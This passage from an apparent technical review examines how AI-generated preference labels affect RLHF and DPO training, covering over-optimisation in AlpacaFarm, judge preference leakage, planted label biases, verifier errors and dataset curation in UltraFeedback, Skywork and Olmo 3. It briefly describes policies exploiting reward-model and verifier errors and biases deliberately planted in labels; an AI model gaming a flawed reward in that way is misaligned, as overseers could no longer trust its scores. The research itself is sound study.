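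The single GPT-4 prompt gave a misleading picture of training, although it looked like the better stand-in for people. It agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 66% of the time. The researchers fitted a reward model to each set of labels and then optimised against it with increasing strength. They used either PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, or best-of-n selection, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. With human labels, the win rate rose and then fell, which is the over-optimisation that theory predicts. The full simulator reproduced the fall. With the single prompt, the win rate kept rising, and choosing the best of 1,024 responses looked much better than PPO, although people preferred PPO.

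The missing ingredient was disagreement. Dubois and colleagues measured how often a new label differed from the majority of three others:

| Source of the labels | Label differs from the majority | Over-optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 35% | Yes |
| 13 simulated annotators, 25% of labels reversed | 43% | Yes |
| 13 simulated annotators, no reversals | 26% | No |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 10% | No |

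A reward model can learn a consistent labeller's rule quite accurately from 10,000 pairs, so the labeller would usually like the responses that the model scores highly. Noisy labels leave more errors in the scores, and optimising the policy harder pushes it further towards responses whose scores are too high by mistake. Under the earlier bound from Chowdhury and colleagues, a developer needs four times as many pairs for the same guarantee at a 25% flip rate, so 10,000 noisy pairs are equivalent to about 2,500 clean ones. At 17.5% they are equivalent to about 4,200, and at 35% only 900. Dubois and colleagues tested these three rates and zero, and 25% was the lowest at which over-optimisation appeared.

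It would be wrong to conclude that consistent AI labels are safe to optimise against. In that part of the experiment GPT-4 supplied the labels and also judged the policies, so any gap between its taste and people's was invisible. The researchers then asked people to judge some of the policies against Davinci003:

| Policy | Win rate, judged by people |
|---|---|
| PPO on human labels | 55% |
| Best of 16, human labels | 51% |
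| PPO on labels from one GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Starting model | 44% |
| PPO on labels from the full simulator | 43% |

Human labels' five-point lead over GPT-4's is suggestive, at about two standard errors, and contrasts with the ties that Lee and colleagues found in the same year. In the last row, people saw no improvement from training on the simulator's labels, whereas the simulated judges had put PPO at 46.8%, up from 36.7% for the starting model. Those judges were the same 13 simulated annotators that had labelled the training data, but without the random reversals.

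The simulator is still useful for its intended purpose, choosing between training methods. Its ranking of methods and existing models had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking, though a simulator can rank methods correctly and still be badly wrong about how much each one helps.

### When the judge is related to the labeller

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether an LLM judge favours models trained on data it generated. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned copies of a small model (the students) on each set of answers. The three large models judged the students against one another on the benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

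Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate of student $i$ over student $j$ when the model that taught $j$ is the judge, and $W_{ii}$ the same student's win rate when its own teacher judges. With $A_i = (W_{ii}+W_{ij})/2$ as the average of the two, the preference leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right].$$

Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 62% of the time when GPT-4o judges and 38% of the time when Gemini judges. Each student's average win rate is then 50%, each teacher raises its own student's win rate 12 points above that average, and the score is 24%.

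That is about what Li and colleagues found for GPT-4o and Gemini. They then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the data. The last column below translates each score into a win rate, on the assumption that the two students are equally good:

| Relation between the judge and the data's author | Leakage score | Student's win rate with the related judge |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% | 62% |
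| Author was trained on the judge's outputs, same prompts | 19.3% | 60% |
| Author was trained on the judge's outputs, new prompts | 22.3% | 61% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% | 54% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% | 51% |

In all these runs the student imitated whole responses. Li and colleagues also tested the case most relevant to AI labelling, in which the large model wrote nothing and only chose between two responses for DPO. The score fell to an average of 5.2%, or a win rate of about 53%. It was 7.7% on one benchmark and 2.7% on the other, and the smaller figure could easily be noise. Labels alone therefore seem to pass on much less of a judge's preferences than text does, but many pipelines, including Banerjee and colleagues', use both. When Li and colleagues diluted the synthetic text with other data, the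 score fell in proportion, with no threshold below which the effect vanished.

Several checks make a simpler explanation less likely. The students started from models with no instruction tuning, so they had not absorbed another model's style. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers, so they weren't knowingly favouring them. A small classifier, however, told the three students apart 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep the content, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini's students fell from 17.5% to 9.0% (with a newer Gemini as judge). Removing the formatting had nearly the same effect. About half of the leakage in that pair therefore seems to come from surface features.

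As a final check, Li and colleagues collected human judgments on pairs of responses in which one response came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs. GPT-4 often chose that model's response when people preferred the other one. The rate of such disagreements was 17.8 percentage points higher than the rate of the reverse, in which people preferred the trained model's response and GPT-4 chose the other. The human judgments matter because the leakage score alone can show that two judges differ, but not that either is wrong.

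For the same reason, a low score doesn't show that a judge is unbiased. The students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had leakage scores of −0.1% and 1.7%, depending on the student's base model. This may mean that neither judge favoured its student, but it could also mean that both judges shared the same preferences. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because Wedgwood and colleagues found high agreement between models. Using a judge from a different company is sensible, but it doesn't replace human judges.

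In research on AI labels, the choice of judge can reverse the result. In the earlier case, 45% of people but 55% of AI labels favour the longer answer, and the tuned policies write long answers 30.9% and 69.1% of the time respectively. If the two policies answer the same prompts, and answers of equal length count as half a win each, people prefer the policy trained on AI labels in 48.1% of comparisons, while the AI labeller prefers it in 51.9%. Researchers who used the labeller as the judge would conclude that AI labels are slightly better than human ones, and a larger sample would only make them more confident. Sharma and colleagues' experiments had this design, as did Ackermann and colleagues' run with GPT-4.1 nano, so their win rates can't reveal a label shift.

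### Pairs that express the same values

A labeller's views can influence the policy only if the paired responses differ in ways relevant to those views. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked how tuning changes a model's stance on contested subjects. They asked the model 550 questions on 11 topics at many points during training, had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing, and recorded how the probability of each stance changed. GPT-4o's classifications matched the researchers' own for 92% of a sample of 100 answers.

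Most of the shift in the model's answers came before it was trained on any preference data. Fine-tuning Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

The researchers then tuned the models on UltraFeedback or on Anthropic's older human-labelled pairs, using PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference model. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token and trains the model to score the preferred response higher by a fixed margin. The researchers describe the changes after tuning as minimal. That is fair for abortion, where no stance moved by more than 0.13 with UltraFeedback, but less so for climate change, where support rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27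 under SimPO.

Bhatia and colleagues suspected the data, because the preferred and rejected responses in both datasets mostly took similar stances and differed in things like tone and wordiness. To test this, they had Qwen2.5 72B write one supporting and one opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. They labeled the supporting response as preferred throughout one version of the dataset and the opposing response as preferred throughout the other, keeping everything else identical.

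The result depended heavily on the algorithm. For Llama 3 3B and immigration:

- DPO raised the probability of support by 0.53 when the labels favoured support. When they favoured opposition, the model moved only part of the way and opposition did not become its main stance.
- SimPO raised support by 0.15 when the labels favoured it.
- PPO changed support by 0.00 in one version and −0.02 in the other.

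PPO's stability comes at least partly from its penalty for moving away from the reference model, since the stance moved further when Bhatia and colleagues weakened the penalty, so it would be a mistake to treat PPO as a safeguard against a labeller's opinions. With DPO, the stance moved further when $\beta$ was larger. The formula for the optimal policy predicts the reverse, so those runs had probably not come near the optimum.

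Du and colleagues' formula shows why the choice of pairs matters so much. If both responses support immigration, the pair contributes nothing to a shift in stance, however strong the labeller's opinion. So a developer who swaps human labels for AI labels on UltraFeedback and sees no change in the model's politics has learned little about the labeller's politics. The same labeller could shift the model's politics a good deal by labelling pairs whose responses disagree, for example because different personas wrote them.

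A judge's bias may also reach a model in less visible ways. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) found that a biased judge's labels could shift a model's preferences even when the responses had nothing to do with the bias, though the effect was inconsistent across targets.

### How the effect grows with the bias

Experiments that plant a bias in one direction and then measure the tuned model are still rare. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) provide the clearest one in *BA-DPO*. They added a signature to each response in 7,177 pairs from UltraFeedback, using first names that American audit studies associate with women or men and with Black or white people. Sixty simulated annotators then voted on the pairs based on response quality and a planted preference for women's names and for names associated with Black people. Each preference averaged about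 1.0 in log-odds. The starting model used all the groups of names about equally often.

| Policy | Woman-coded names | Black-coded names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B before DPO | 49.8% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B after DPO | 96.4% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B before DPO | 46.5% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after DPO | 96.7% | 98.6% |

One third of the annotators had the opposite racial preference, so the votes partly cancelled out. In pairs that differed only in the name, the Black-coded name won about 67% of the time (log-odds of 0.70). DPO turned that preference into near-exclusive use of Black-coded names, much as in the earlier length example.

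Another experiment by Ferrara and colleagues comes close to varying the size of the annotators' bias. They took the DPO-tuned Qwen model, which signed with a woman's name 96% of the time, and tried to shift it back towards men's names. They had it write new answers, made pairs that differed only in the signature, and trained it on these with a fixed offset in the DPO loss. The offset has the same optimum as labels with a constant lean towards men's names, so its size can stand for the size of a labeller's bias. With the penalty $\beta$ set to 0.1, the optimal policy's log-odds should shift by ten times the lean.

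| Equivalent lean of the labels | Log-odds lean | Predicted shift | Actual shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% to 42% | 0.34 | 3.39 | 2.24 |
| 61% to 39% | 0.44 | 4.42 | 3.13 |
| 63% to 37% | 0.51 | 5.13 | 3.79 |

The actual shift rose almost linearly with the predicted shift, by about 0.9 of a unit for each unit predicted, after a fixed shortfall that the researchers attribute to the limited length of training. Even the weakest lean changed the policy's odds by a factor of more than nine and cut the share of women's names from 96% to 74%. These are three runs from a single seed, with pairs far cleaner than those in any real dataset. Still, they directly test the earlier formula, which fits the results well apart from the shortfall. The results give developers no reason to expect a small bias to disappear because it falls below some threshold.

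More evidence comes from a related field, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where a program called a verifier supplies the reward. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted different errors in the verifier. One model ended at 84.0% accuracy when the verifier randomly accepted 20% of wrong answers, but at 66.9% when it accepted every number with a relative error below 1. For a second model, the figures were 89.7% and 50.8%. The two verifiers may have accepted different shares of wrong answers, so the gap may not be due only to the pattern of errors. Rejecting correct answers that contained a certain formatting mark did little harm, and the two models ended at 85.2% and 93.0%.

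One planted error, a verifier that accepted any answer containing the word "python", had no effect because the instruction-tuned model in that run never wrote the word and so was never rewarded for it. Shapira and colleagues' covariance formula predicts this result for a trait that the starting model never shows. The damage from a labeller's bias therefore depends on the policy as well as the labeller, and the same AI labels could harm one model but not another.

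*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, similarly distinguishes errors that a policy can exploit from errors that it can't, which behave much like noise. In one experiment it covers, the wrong reference answers came from the model's own typical mistakes. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when these answers made up 10% of the labels and by 9.8 points when they made up all of them. In another, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. These thresholds can't be compared with the 70% agreement between AI labellers and people, because they come from maths problems, which have correct answers.

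### How closely planted biases resemble natural ones

The planted biases are simpler than natural ones, and this probably affects the results. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, distinguish two ways DPO can learn to reward an irrelevant feature. The labels may favour the feature directly, or the feature may tend to accompany real quality and be rewarded along with it. The names planted by Ferrara and colleagues test only the direct route, because a signature has nothing to do with how good the answer is. Length can be rewarded in both ways, since longer answers often do contain more.

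The second route can work even when the labeller is unbiased, as Shapira and colleagues' formula also predicts. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found that tuning can spread an unwanted trait to nearly every response when the better responses happen to have it.

Ferrara and colleagues also ran their method on natural biases, using MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair. The annotators favoured longer answers and answers with Markdown formatting almost equally, with log-odds of 0.99 and 0.98. Both preferences were about as strong as the planted bias. DPO made the 0.5B model's answers 96 tokens longer, an increase of a third, but raised the share of answers with Markdown only from 58.3% to 61.8%, which is within the margin of error. The bias towards Markdown had still entered the model's implicit reward, which predicted the annotators' choices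 better on pairs that differed in formatting than on pairs that didn't.

One possible reason is that the two responses differed clearly in length in 59% of judgments but in Markdown use in only 26%, so training offered fewer chances to learn the formatting preference. Whatever the cause, a developer can't use the strength of a bias in the labels to predict how far the policy will move. The linear relationship in the signature experiment holds for one feature in one setting, and the slope may be quite different for another.

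Natural biases are also harder to remove. Ferrara and colleagues' correction represents the annotators' bias with a separate term, so that the policy doesn't have to learn it. The correction undid 81% to 95% of the planted shift but only about half of the added length. Some of that length was presumably worth keeping, so the smaller reduction is not necessarily a failure. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier work in which two corrections for length bias also lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

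MultiPref's annotators are people, and there is less evidence on how AI labellers' natural biases compare with planted ones. In an experiment with image generators, *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) replaced three quarters of the human labels with labels from AI models, labels that systematically favoured animated pictures, or randomly reversed labels. Compared with ordinary DPO, a version that corrects for labelling errors helped most with the AI labels and the planted systematic bias, which suggests that the AI models' errors were more like a consistent bias than random reversals. For text, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that a model tuned on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one tuned on labels that simply favoured the larger model's response, possibly because of GPT-4o's known bias towards longer answers.

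Experiments that change only the labels leave out the signals that response shift adds. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) held the prompts and the quality gap between responses fixed, and found that DPO did worse when all the pairs came from the same two models than when they came from a larger pool. Its explanation is that the policy learned quirks that distinguished one model's writing from the other's.

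Simulated noise is also unrealistic. The simulator in AlpacaFarm is as likely to reverse an easy verdict as a close one, while people presumably disagree mostly about close ones. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) draws new errors each time the model is given a problem, and it acknowledges that this doesn't represent a verifier with persistent blind spots. An AI labeller that consistently misjudges one kind of answer has such blind spots, so an optimistic result from random noise shouldn't apply to it.

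The most fundamental difference between a planted bias and a real one is that whoever plants a bias knows it is a bias. Ferrara and colleagues prove that differences between annotators' biases can be estimated from their votes, but the size of a bias they all share cannot. If every annotator prefers longer answers, the votes look the same whether the annotators are biased or longer answers are really better. Someone has to decide which it is, or find judgments from people known not to share the bias. The problem is worse with AI labels because a single model often supplies every vote.

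## What the records of large preference datasets show

GPT-4 supplied every label in UltraFeedback, the dataset that popularised synthetic preference pairs in 2023. No one introduced its biases deliberately, so the wrong labels could not be known in advance. The evidence comes from makers and users of such datasets, who recorded how they built them, which errors they found later, and which changes to the data improved the models. These records describe training at the scale of released models, but the pipelines they compare often differ in several ways at once.

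### UltraFeedback

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, it drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca 7B. The pool included strong and weak members of the same model families, so that no family's style would always go with good answers or always with bad ones.

GPT-4 read all four responses to a prompt together and scored each from 1 to 5 for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Then, in a separate request for each response, it wrote a critique and gave an overall score. This produced 340,025 preference pairs. Four responses make six pairs, so rankings without ties would have produced about 383,800. The missing 11% are presumably ties.

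As a check, three students compared 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback and the rest from test sets. GPT-4 agreed with a student 59.7% of the time, while two students agreed with each other 56.1% of the time. Ties were allowed, so chance agreement is 33% and these figures can't be compared with the 70% that Wedgwood and colleagues found. GPT-4 matched the students' majority on 68.6% of pairs. An expert also determined which answers to the reasoning questions were correct. The students' overall rates of wins, ties and losses were close to the expert's, but GPT-4 gave too few ties and too many losses.

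Cui and colleagues also trained one reward model on UltraFeedback alone and another on UltraFeedback plus three human-labelled datasets. The tests below measure how often each model picked the response people preferred.

| Source of the human test labels | UltraFeedback only | With human datasets added |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| OpenAI, summaries | 66.8% | 74.0% |
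| Reddit | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| OpenAI, answers from web searches | 65.1% | 65.2% |

Adding human data from the first three sources improved accuracy by four to seven points on those sources and by almost nothing on the fourth, so the model seems to have learned what those raters like about those kinds of text. A developer who adds human labels from one group shouldn't expect them to bring the model closer to the preferences of people in general.

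DPO needs one winner and one loser per prompt. As *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* describes, the widely used version of UltraFeedback takes the response with the highest overall score as the winner and a random one of the other three as the loser. Staff at Argilla, a company that makes labelling tools, noticed that some of the highest-rated winners were bad. GPT-4's critiques of these responses were harsh, but the recorded score was usually 10, the maximum. dvilasuero wrote in the documentation of Argilla's model Notus that there were about 2,000 such examples and that the training data of Zephyr, a popular open chatbot, also contained them.

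Two thousand errors affect at most about 3% of the prompts. But a response wrongly scored 10 almost always wins when the top-scoring response is chosen, so these errors do more damage than random mistakes in the middle of the scale would have.

To fix the faulty scores, Argilla replaced the overall score with the average of the four separate ratings, and the winner changed for about half of the prompts. The faulty scores can explain only a small part of that. Most of the changes arose because GPT-4's overall scores and its separate ratings favoured different responses, or because ties were broken differently. A labeller may therefore change its verdict when the question changes slightly, even if it reliably repeats its verdicts on the same question, as Banerjee and colleagues' labeller did.

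Other researchers have since found additional doubtful labels. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), an independently trained reward model agreed with about 75% of UltraFeedback's orderings. Llama and Qwen models tuned without the pairs it disagreed on did better on almost all benchmarks. Many of the removed pairs were near-ties from which a model could learn little, so their labels were not necessarily wrong.

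Reducing four scores to one binary label also hides a choice between values. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) points out that when the more helpful response is less safe, the label has to favour one of the two qualities. Safety isn't among the four criteria, and Cui and colleagues deliberately added no safety-oriented conversations. So whenever the two qualities conflict, the label ranks one above the other without anyone having decided how much safety should count.

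UltraFeedback's design has stayed in use longer than its data. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, used the same scheme for its model Tülu 3, with GPT-4o as the labeller. *ActiveUltraFeedback* still used the four criteria in March 2026, though its stated aim was to compare ways of choosing pairs, not to replace human judgment altogether.

### Sorting 40 million pairs

By 2025, the public supply of preference pairs was large and mostly synthetic. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the company Skywork AI collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contain text that a language model wrote. The researchers called the collection SynPref-40M and kept 26 million of its pairs to train eight reward models, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

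Among reward models trained separately on each popular dataset, the best averaged 69.4 across seven benchmarks. A model trained on all the datasets together averaged 68.9, so there was good reason to sort the data first. The model trained on 100,000 votes from LMArena averaged only 61.7, but it beat the models trained on every other dataset on the benchmark made of LMArena votes. The ranking of datasets therefore depends on whose preferences the benchmark measures.

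Sorting began with a language model that described each pair: the type of task, whether the preference was objective, how controversial it was, what qualities a good response should have, and how to judge this particular pair. Eight rounds of labelling followed, covering about a million pairs in all. Each round worked roughly like this:

1. People label a "gold" set of pairs.
2. The researchers train a reward model on a larger AI-labelled "silver" set and test it on the gold set.
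3. They look for new pairs that resemble the gold pairs on which the reward model did badly. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to people's choice, they retrieve eight similar pairs when $p \le 0.5$ and $\lceil 8(1-p)\rceil$ otherwise. A gold pair with $p = 0.6$ brings in four new pairs, and one with $p = 0.95$ brings in one.
4. For each new pair, they find up to eight similar gold pairs and put these, with the human labels, into the prompts of several AI labellers. Each labeller votes more than once, and the researchers combine the votes across models.
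5. The new labels join the silver set.

Fewer than 20 human annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That makes roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, less than half a percent of the final 26 million. At the reported cost of $0.10 to $0.70 each, the human labels cost between about $8,000 and $82,000 in total.

The remaining tens of millions of pairs went through automatic filters. One filter kept a pair if its existing label matched the preference of the best reward model from the eight rounds; otherwise, the AI labellers judged the pair again with human examples in the prompt. Another filter used a "gold" reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. It kept a pair if the original label matched the gold model's preference and that of either the AI labellers or the best reward model.

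Consistency filters can easily entrench a shared bias, as the unanimous grammar labels showed, so Liu and colleagues had people check samples of the filtered labels. People agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models had kept and 92% of those they had reversed. With two older reward models, the figures were 71% and 60%. Reversing labels is barely worthwhile at 60% agreement, so the filter needed a reward model that had already learned from good labels.

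### How much the human labels added

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the pipeline only in the first round, because repeating all eight rounds for every variant would have taken too long. Filtering new pairs with AI labellers alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 point, which they concede could be chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points over the seed model, the reward model trained on the small starting set. Adding similar human-labelled examples to the AI labellers' prompts produced a score 0.9 points higher than AI labelling without them.

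They also compared complete runs on an early version of the data, which had 16 million pairs. "Reversed pairs" in the table are discarded pairs that the researchers put back with the labels swapped.

| Data after eight rounds | Average score |
|---|---|
| No curation | 72.2 |
| Curated by AI labellers and a reward model, without human examples | 74.2 |
| The same, plus reversed pairs | 74.5 |
| Curated with human guidance | 79.0 |
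| The same, plus reversed pairs | 83.0 |

The seed model had scored 71.0 after filtering, so curation without human examples did help, but human guidance helped about two and a half times as much. The real gap may be larger, because the reward model in the AI-only run appears to come from the human-guided pipeline. The reversed pairs added four points when human labels had guided the curation and almost nothing when they hadn't, which suggests that the AI-only run was much less accurate at identifying wrong labels.

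Adding 12 million uncurated pairs helped very little, and the reward model still did not beat the seed model. This suggests consistent bias in the labels more than random noise, although repetitive prompts or a reward model that had reached its capacity could produce the same result. By contrast, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on only about 290,000 pairs from the early version of the curated data outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

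### What counts as a human label

Skywork's annotators could use search engines and leading AI models when comparing responses. They had to check facts with a search engine, and they used a language model to run code. On objective questions, a language model had often marked each response as correct or incorrect before the annotator saw the pair. A language model also wrote the instructions for judging the pair, and people corrected them. Liu and colleagues count the result as human annotation because they forbade annotators to rely entirely on AI and made them responsible for the final decision.

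How much these aids mattered is clear from a separate test. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs, each under different conditions, and the researchers trained a reward model on each:

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain over the seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also the AI-written description and instructions | 72.1 | 1.1 |
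| The full protocol, with search and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Reward models trained on the three sets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points, so chance differences in the data could easily explain the gain of 0.4, but not the gain of 3.2. The first-round gain of 2.3 points for human curation therefore compares people who had AI help with AI labellers working without people. For ordinary crowdworkers, who usually see just the conversation and two responses, the gain of 0.4 is the better guide, and it is hard to distinguish from the 0.1 for AI labellers.

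Liu and colleagues also measured how often different methods reproduced the gold labels:

| Labelling method | Objective preferences | Subjective preferences |
|---|---|---|
| AI labellers alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI labellers with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| AI labellers with human curation and retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

AI labellers trail unaided people by 6 points on objective preferences and by 13 on subjective ones, where a tool has no fact to look up. The comparison favours AI-assisted methods because AI-assisted people made the gold labels. Unaided people disagreed with those labels on roughly one objective pair in five and one subjective pair in four. The assisted label is probably better on questions of fact, but it is less obvious why a person's first choice on a matter of taste should give way to one made under written instructions.

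It has also become hard to tell whose preferences the gold set represents. Annotators applied a prescribed standard, which Liu and colleagues admit may leave out minority preferences. They prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. The gold set therefore records careful, assisted judgments of fairly clear cases and provides little evidence about the divided populations in the earlier examples.

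The scores need careful interpretation because the seven benchmarks mostly use labels from automatic checks or language models, and several test correctness in mathematics, code or knowledge. But the gains also appeared in tests against human preferences. On LMArena votes, the best 8-billion-parameter model trained on the 26 million pairs scored 77.3, compared with 62.2 for Skywork's previous model of the same size. On an internal set of human judgments, it agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

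Better reward models also produced better policies, at least according to LLM judges. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks. Reinforcement learning against an older Skywork reward model lowered its average to 31.6. Training the same starting model against the new reward model raised the average to 40.9, slightly above the 40.2 of Meta's own tuned version.

Stronger AI labellers might need less human guidance. The labellers improved during the project, from early ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the last ones, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 with web search. When Liu and colleagues combined all their AI labellers into a single judge, it averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, level with the best model trained on the 26 million pairs. They couldn't afford to curate millions of pairs automatically with the newest models, so the gain of 0.1 point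 reflects the AI labellers of the first round.

### Pairs that need no labeller

Another way to label a pair is to know in advance which response should be better. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng and colleagues have a larger and a smaller model answer the same prompt and always label the larger model's response as preferred, without a person or an AI labeller looking at the pair.

One study compared the Tülu 3 preference data, which had cost about $10,000 in GPT-4o labels, with a cheaper set that paired responses from Qwen 2.5 3B with ones from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Both tests used the same prompts and the same starting model, which averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. DPO raised this average to 63.0 with the original Tülu 3 pairs and to 63.4 with the Qwen pairs, although GPT-4o rated the winning responses in the Qwen pairs lower, at 3.98 out of 5 against 4.44.

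GPT-4o then relabelled the pairs that had been labelled by model size. Its labels matched the "larger is better" rule on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on its labels gave a score of 62.9. So on these pairs, GPT-4o's judgment added nothing measurable to knowing which model wrote each response. When the responses come from models of clearly different strength, most sensible labellers will agree, so comparing labellers on such data will tend to show little difference between them.

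A small experiment by Geng and colleagues with bold section headings shows how a model can learn from responses no better than its own. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 bold sections per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three sections lowered the number to 4.4. Using DPO to make it prefer answers with three sections over answers with two raised the number to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the labels instead produced 1.1 sections per answer, and using three sections in both answers left the number close to 5.9.

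DPO had pushed the model in the direction of the difference between the responses, far past either of them. This is useful if the difference is quality, but DPO amplifies any other habit that distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one just as effectively.

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a simple classifier. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher match the true rule, with 1 for a perfect match. Training the student to prefer the stronger teacher's answers improves it, given enough dimensions and the right amount of training, if

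$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_\Delta\rangle.$$

Here $e_0$ is the part of the student's parameters that points away from the true rule, and $e_\Delta$ is the same part of the difference between the teachers. The left side is the useful signal. The right side is large when the stronger teacher's distinctive mistakes resemble the student's own. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated mistakes barely overlap, so the right side is usually close to zero, but language models' mistakes may be related. For example, if the student is too wordy and the stronger teacher is wordier than the weaker one, the two vectors point the same way and training makes the problem worse.

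Geng and colleagues used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter student on each of the 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. The student's performance improved with the quality gap up to about 0.55 points on the five-point scale and then levelled off. Preferring the 72B model's responses over those of the 32B or the 14B made the student worse. The rejected responses in these two pairings were probably much better than anything the student could write, and DPO taught it to avoid them.

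### Olmo 3

Ai2 adopted this approach for its open models, and *Olmo 3* (2025) documents the decision in unusual detail. For the reasoning version, the team built 200,000 pairs in which a response from Qwen3 32B is preferred to one from Qwen3 0.6B. Training a 7-billion-parameter development model to imitate the preferred responses lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. About a sixth of the prompts came from UltraFeedback, which had been released two years earlier, but the team did not use its labels.

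For the ordinary chat version, the team first tried to modernise the UltraFeedback recipe. They replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the labeller and used newer models to write the responses. The table gives averages over nine benchmarks:

| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.9 |
| Data from the previous model, Olmo 2 | 55.5 |
| Updated recipe with GPT-4.1 labels | 55.4 |
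| The same, with weak models' responses always included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the lowest-scored response as the loser | 57.4 |
| Larger model over smaller, no labeller | 57.6 |
| GPT-4.1 labels and larger-over-smaller pairs combined | 60.4 |

A better labeller and better responses brought no overall gain. The team attributes this to the new responses all being good, which left little contrast to learn from. Using deliberately worse responses as the rejected ones did help.

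The average score barely changed, but the score on AlpacaEval rose from 35.2 with the old data to 47.5 with the updated recipe, while several other scores fell. AlpacaEval is the only one of the nine benchmarks that uses an LLM judge. The answers may have been better for chat, or GPT-4.1 and the judge may favor the same kinds of answers.

Combining both kinds of pair gave the best result, so the AI labels contributed something that model size didn't. But the contribution was narrow, since more than two thirds of the gain over larger-over-smaller pairs alone came from one reasoning benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard.

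Both GPT-4.1 labelling and the size rule favoured longer responses. In a fifth of the pairs, the preferred response was longer than the rejected one by at least 538 tokens with GPT-4.1 labels and 564 with the size rule. Dropping the AI labeller did not remove the bias, because larger models write more. The team therefore kept chat pairs only if their responses differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered some scores, particularly in mathematics, but people in the team's informal trials almost always preferred the more concise model, and Ai2 chose it. At the 7-billion-parameter size, it also performed better after reinforcement learning.

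In this pipeline, people's preferences entered mainly through those trials, in which a few people at Ai2 read the models' outputs and overruled the benchmarks. This safeguard takes much less work than labeling hundreds of thousands of pairs, but it only catches flaws that a handful of colleagues can notice, such as wordiness.

Scores on AlpacaEval and a logic benchmark also stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs that ranked a larger model's response above a smaller model's, so the team tuned the dataset's size. The larger chat model's safety score fell from 92.1 to 88.9 during preference tuning, while the scores of the smaller chat and reasoning models rose slightly.

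### What developers disclose

This level of detail is available because Ai2 publishes its data. For the leading closed models, the mixture of human and AI preferences remains unknown, as Lambert's textbook notes, and even a full list of preference pairs would now leave something out. Lambert names GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash among the models whose developers use newer forms of distillation. In one common version, the student writes a response and a teacher model evaluates every token $a_t$ in it:

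$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_T(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ the student and $s_t$ the text so far. Training encourages tokens that the teacher finds likelier than the student does and discourages the rest. The teacher's tastes can pass to the student this way without anyone ever recording a preference pair.

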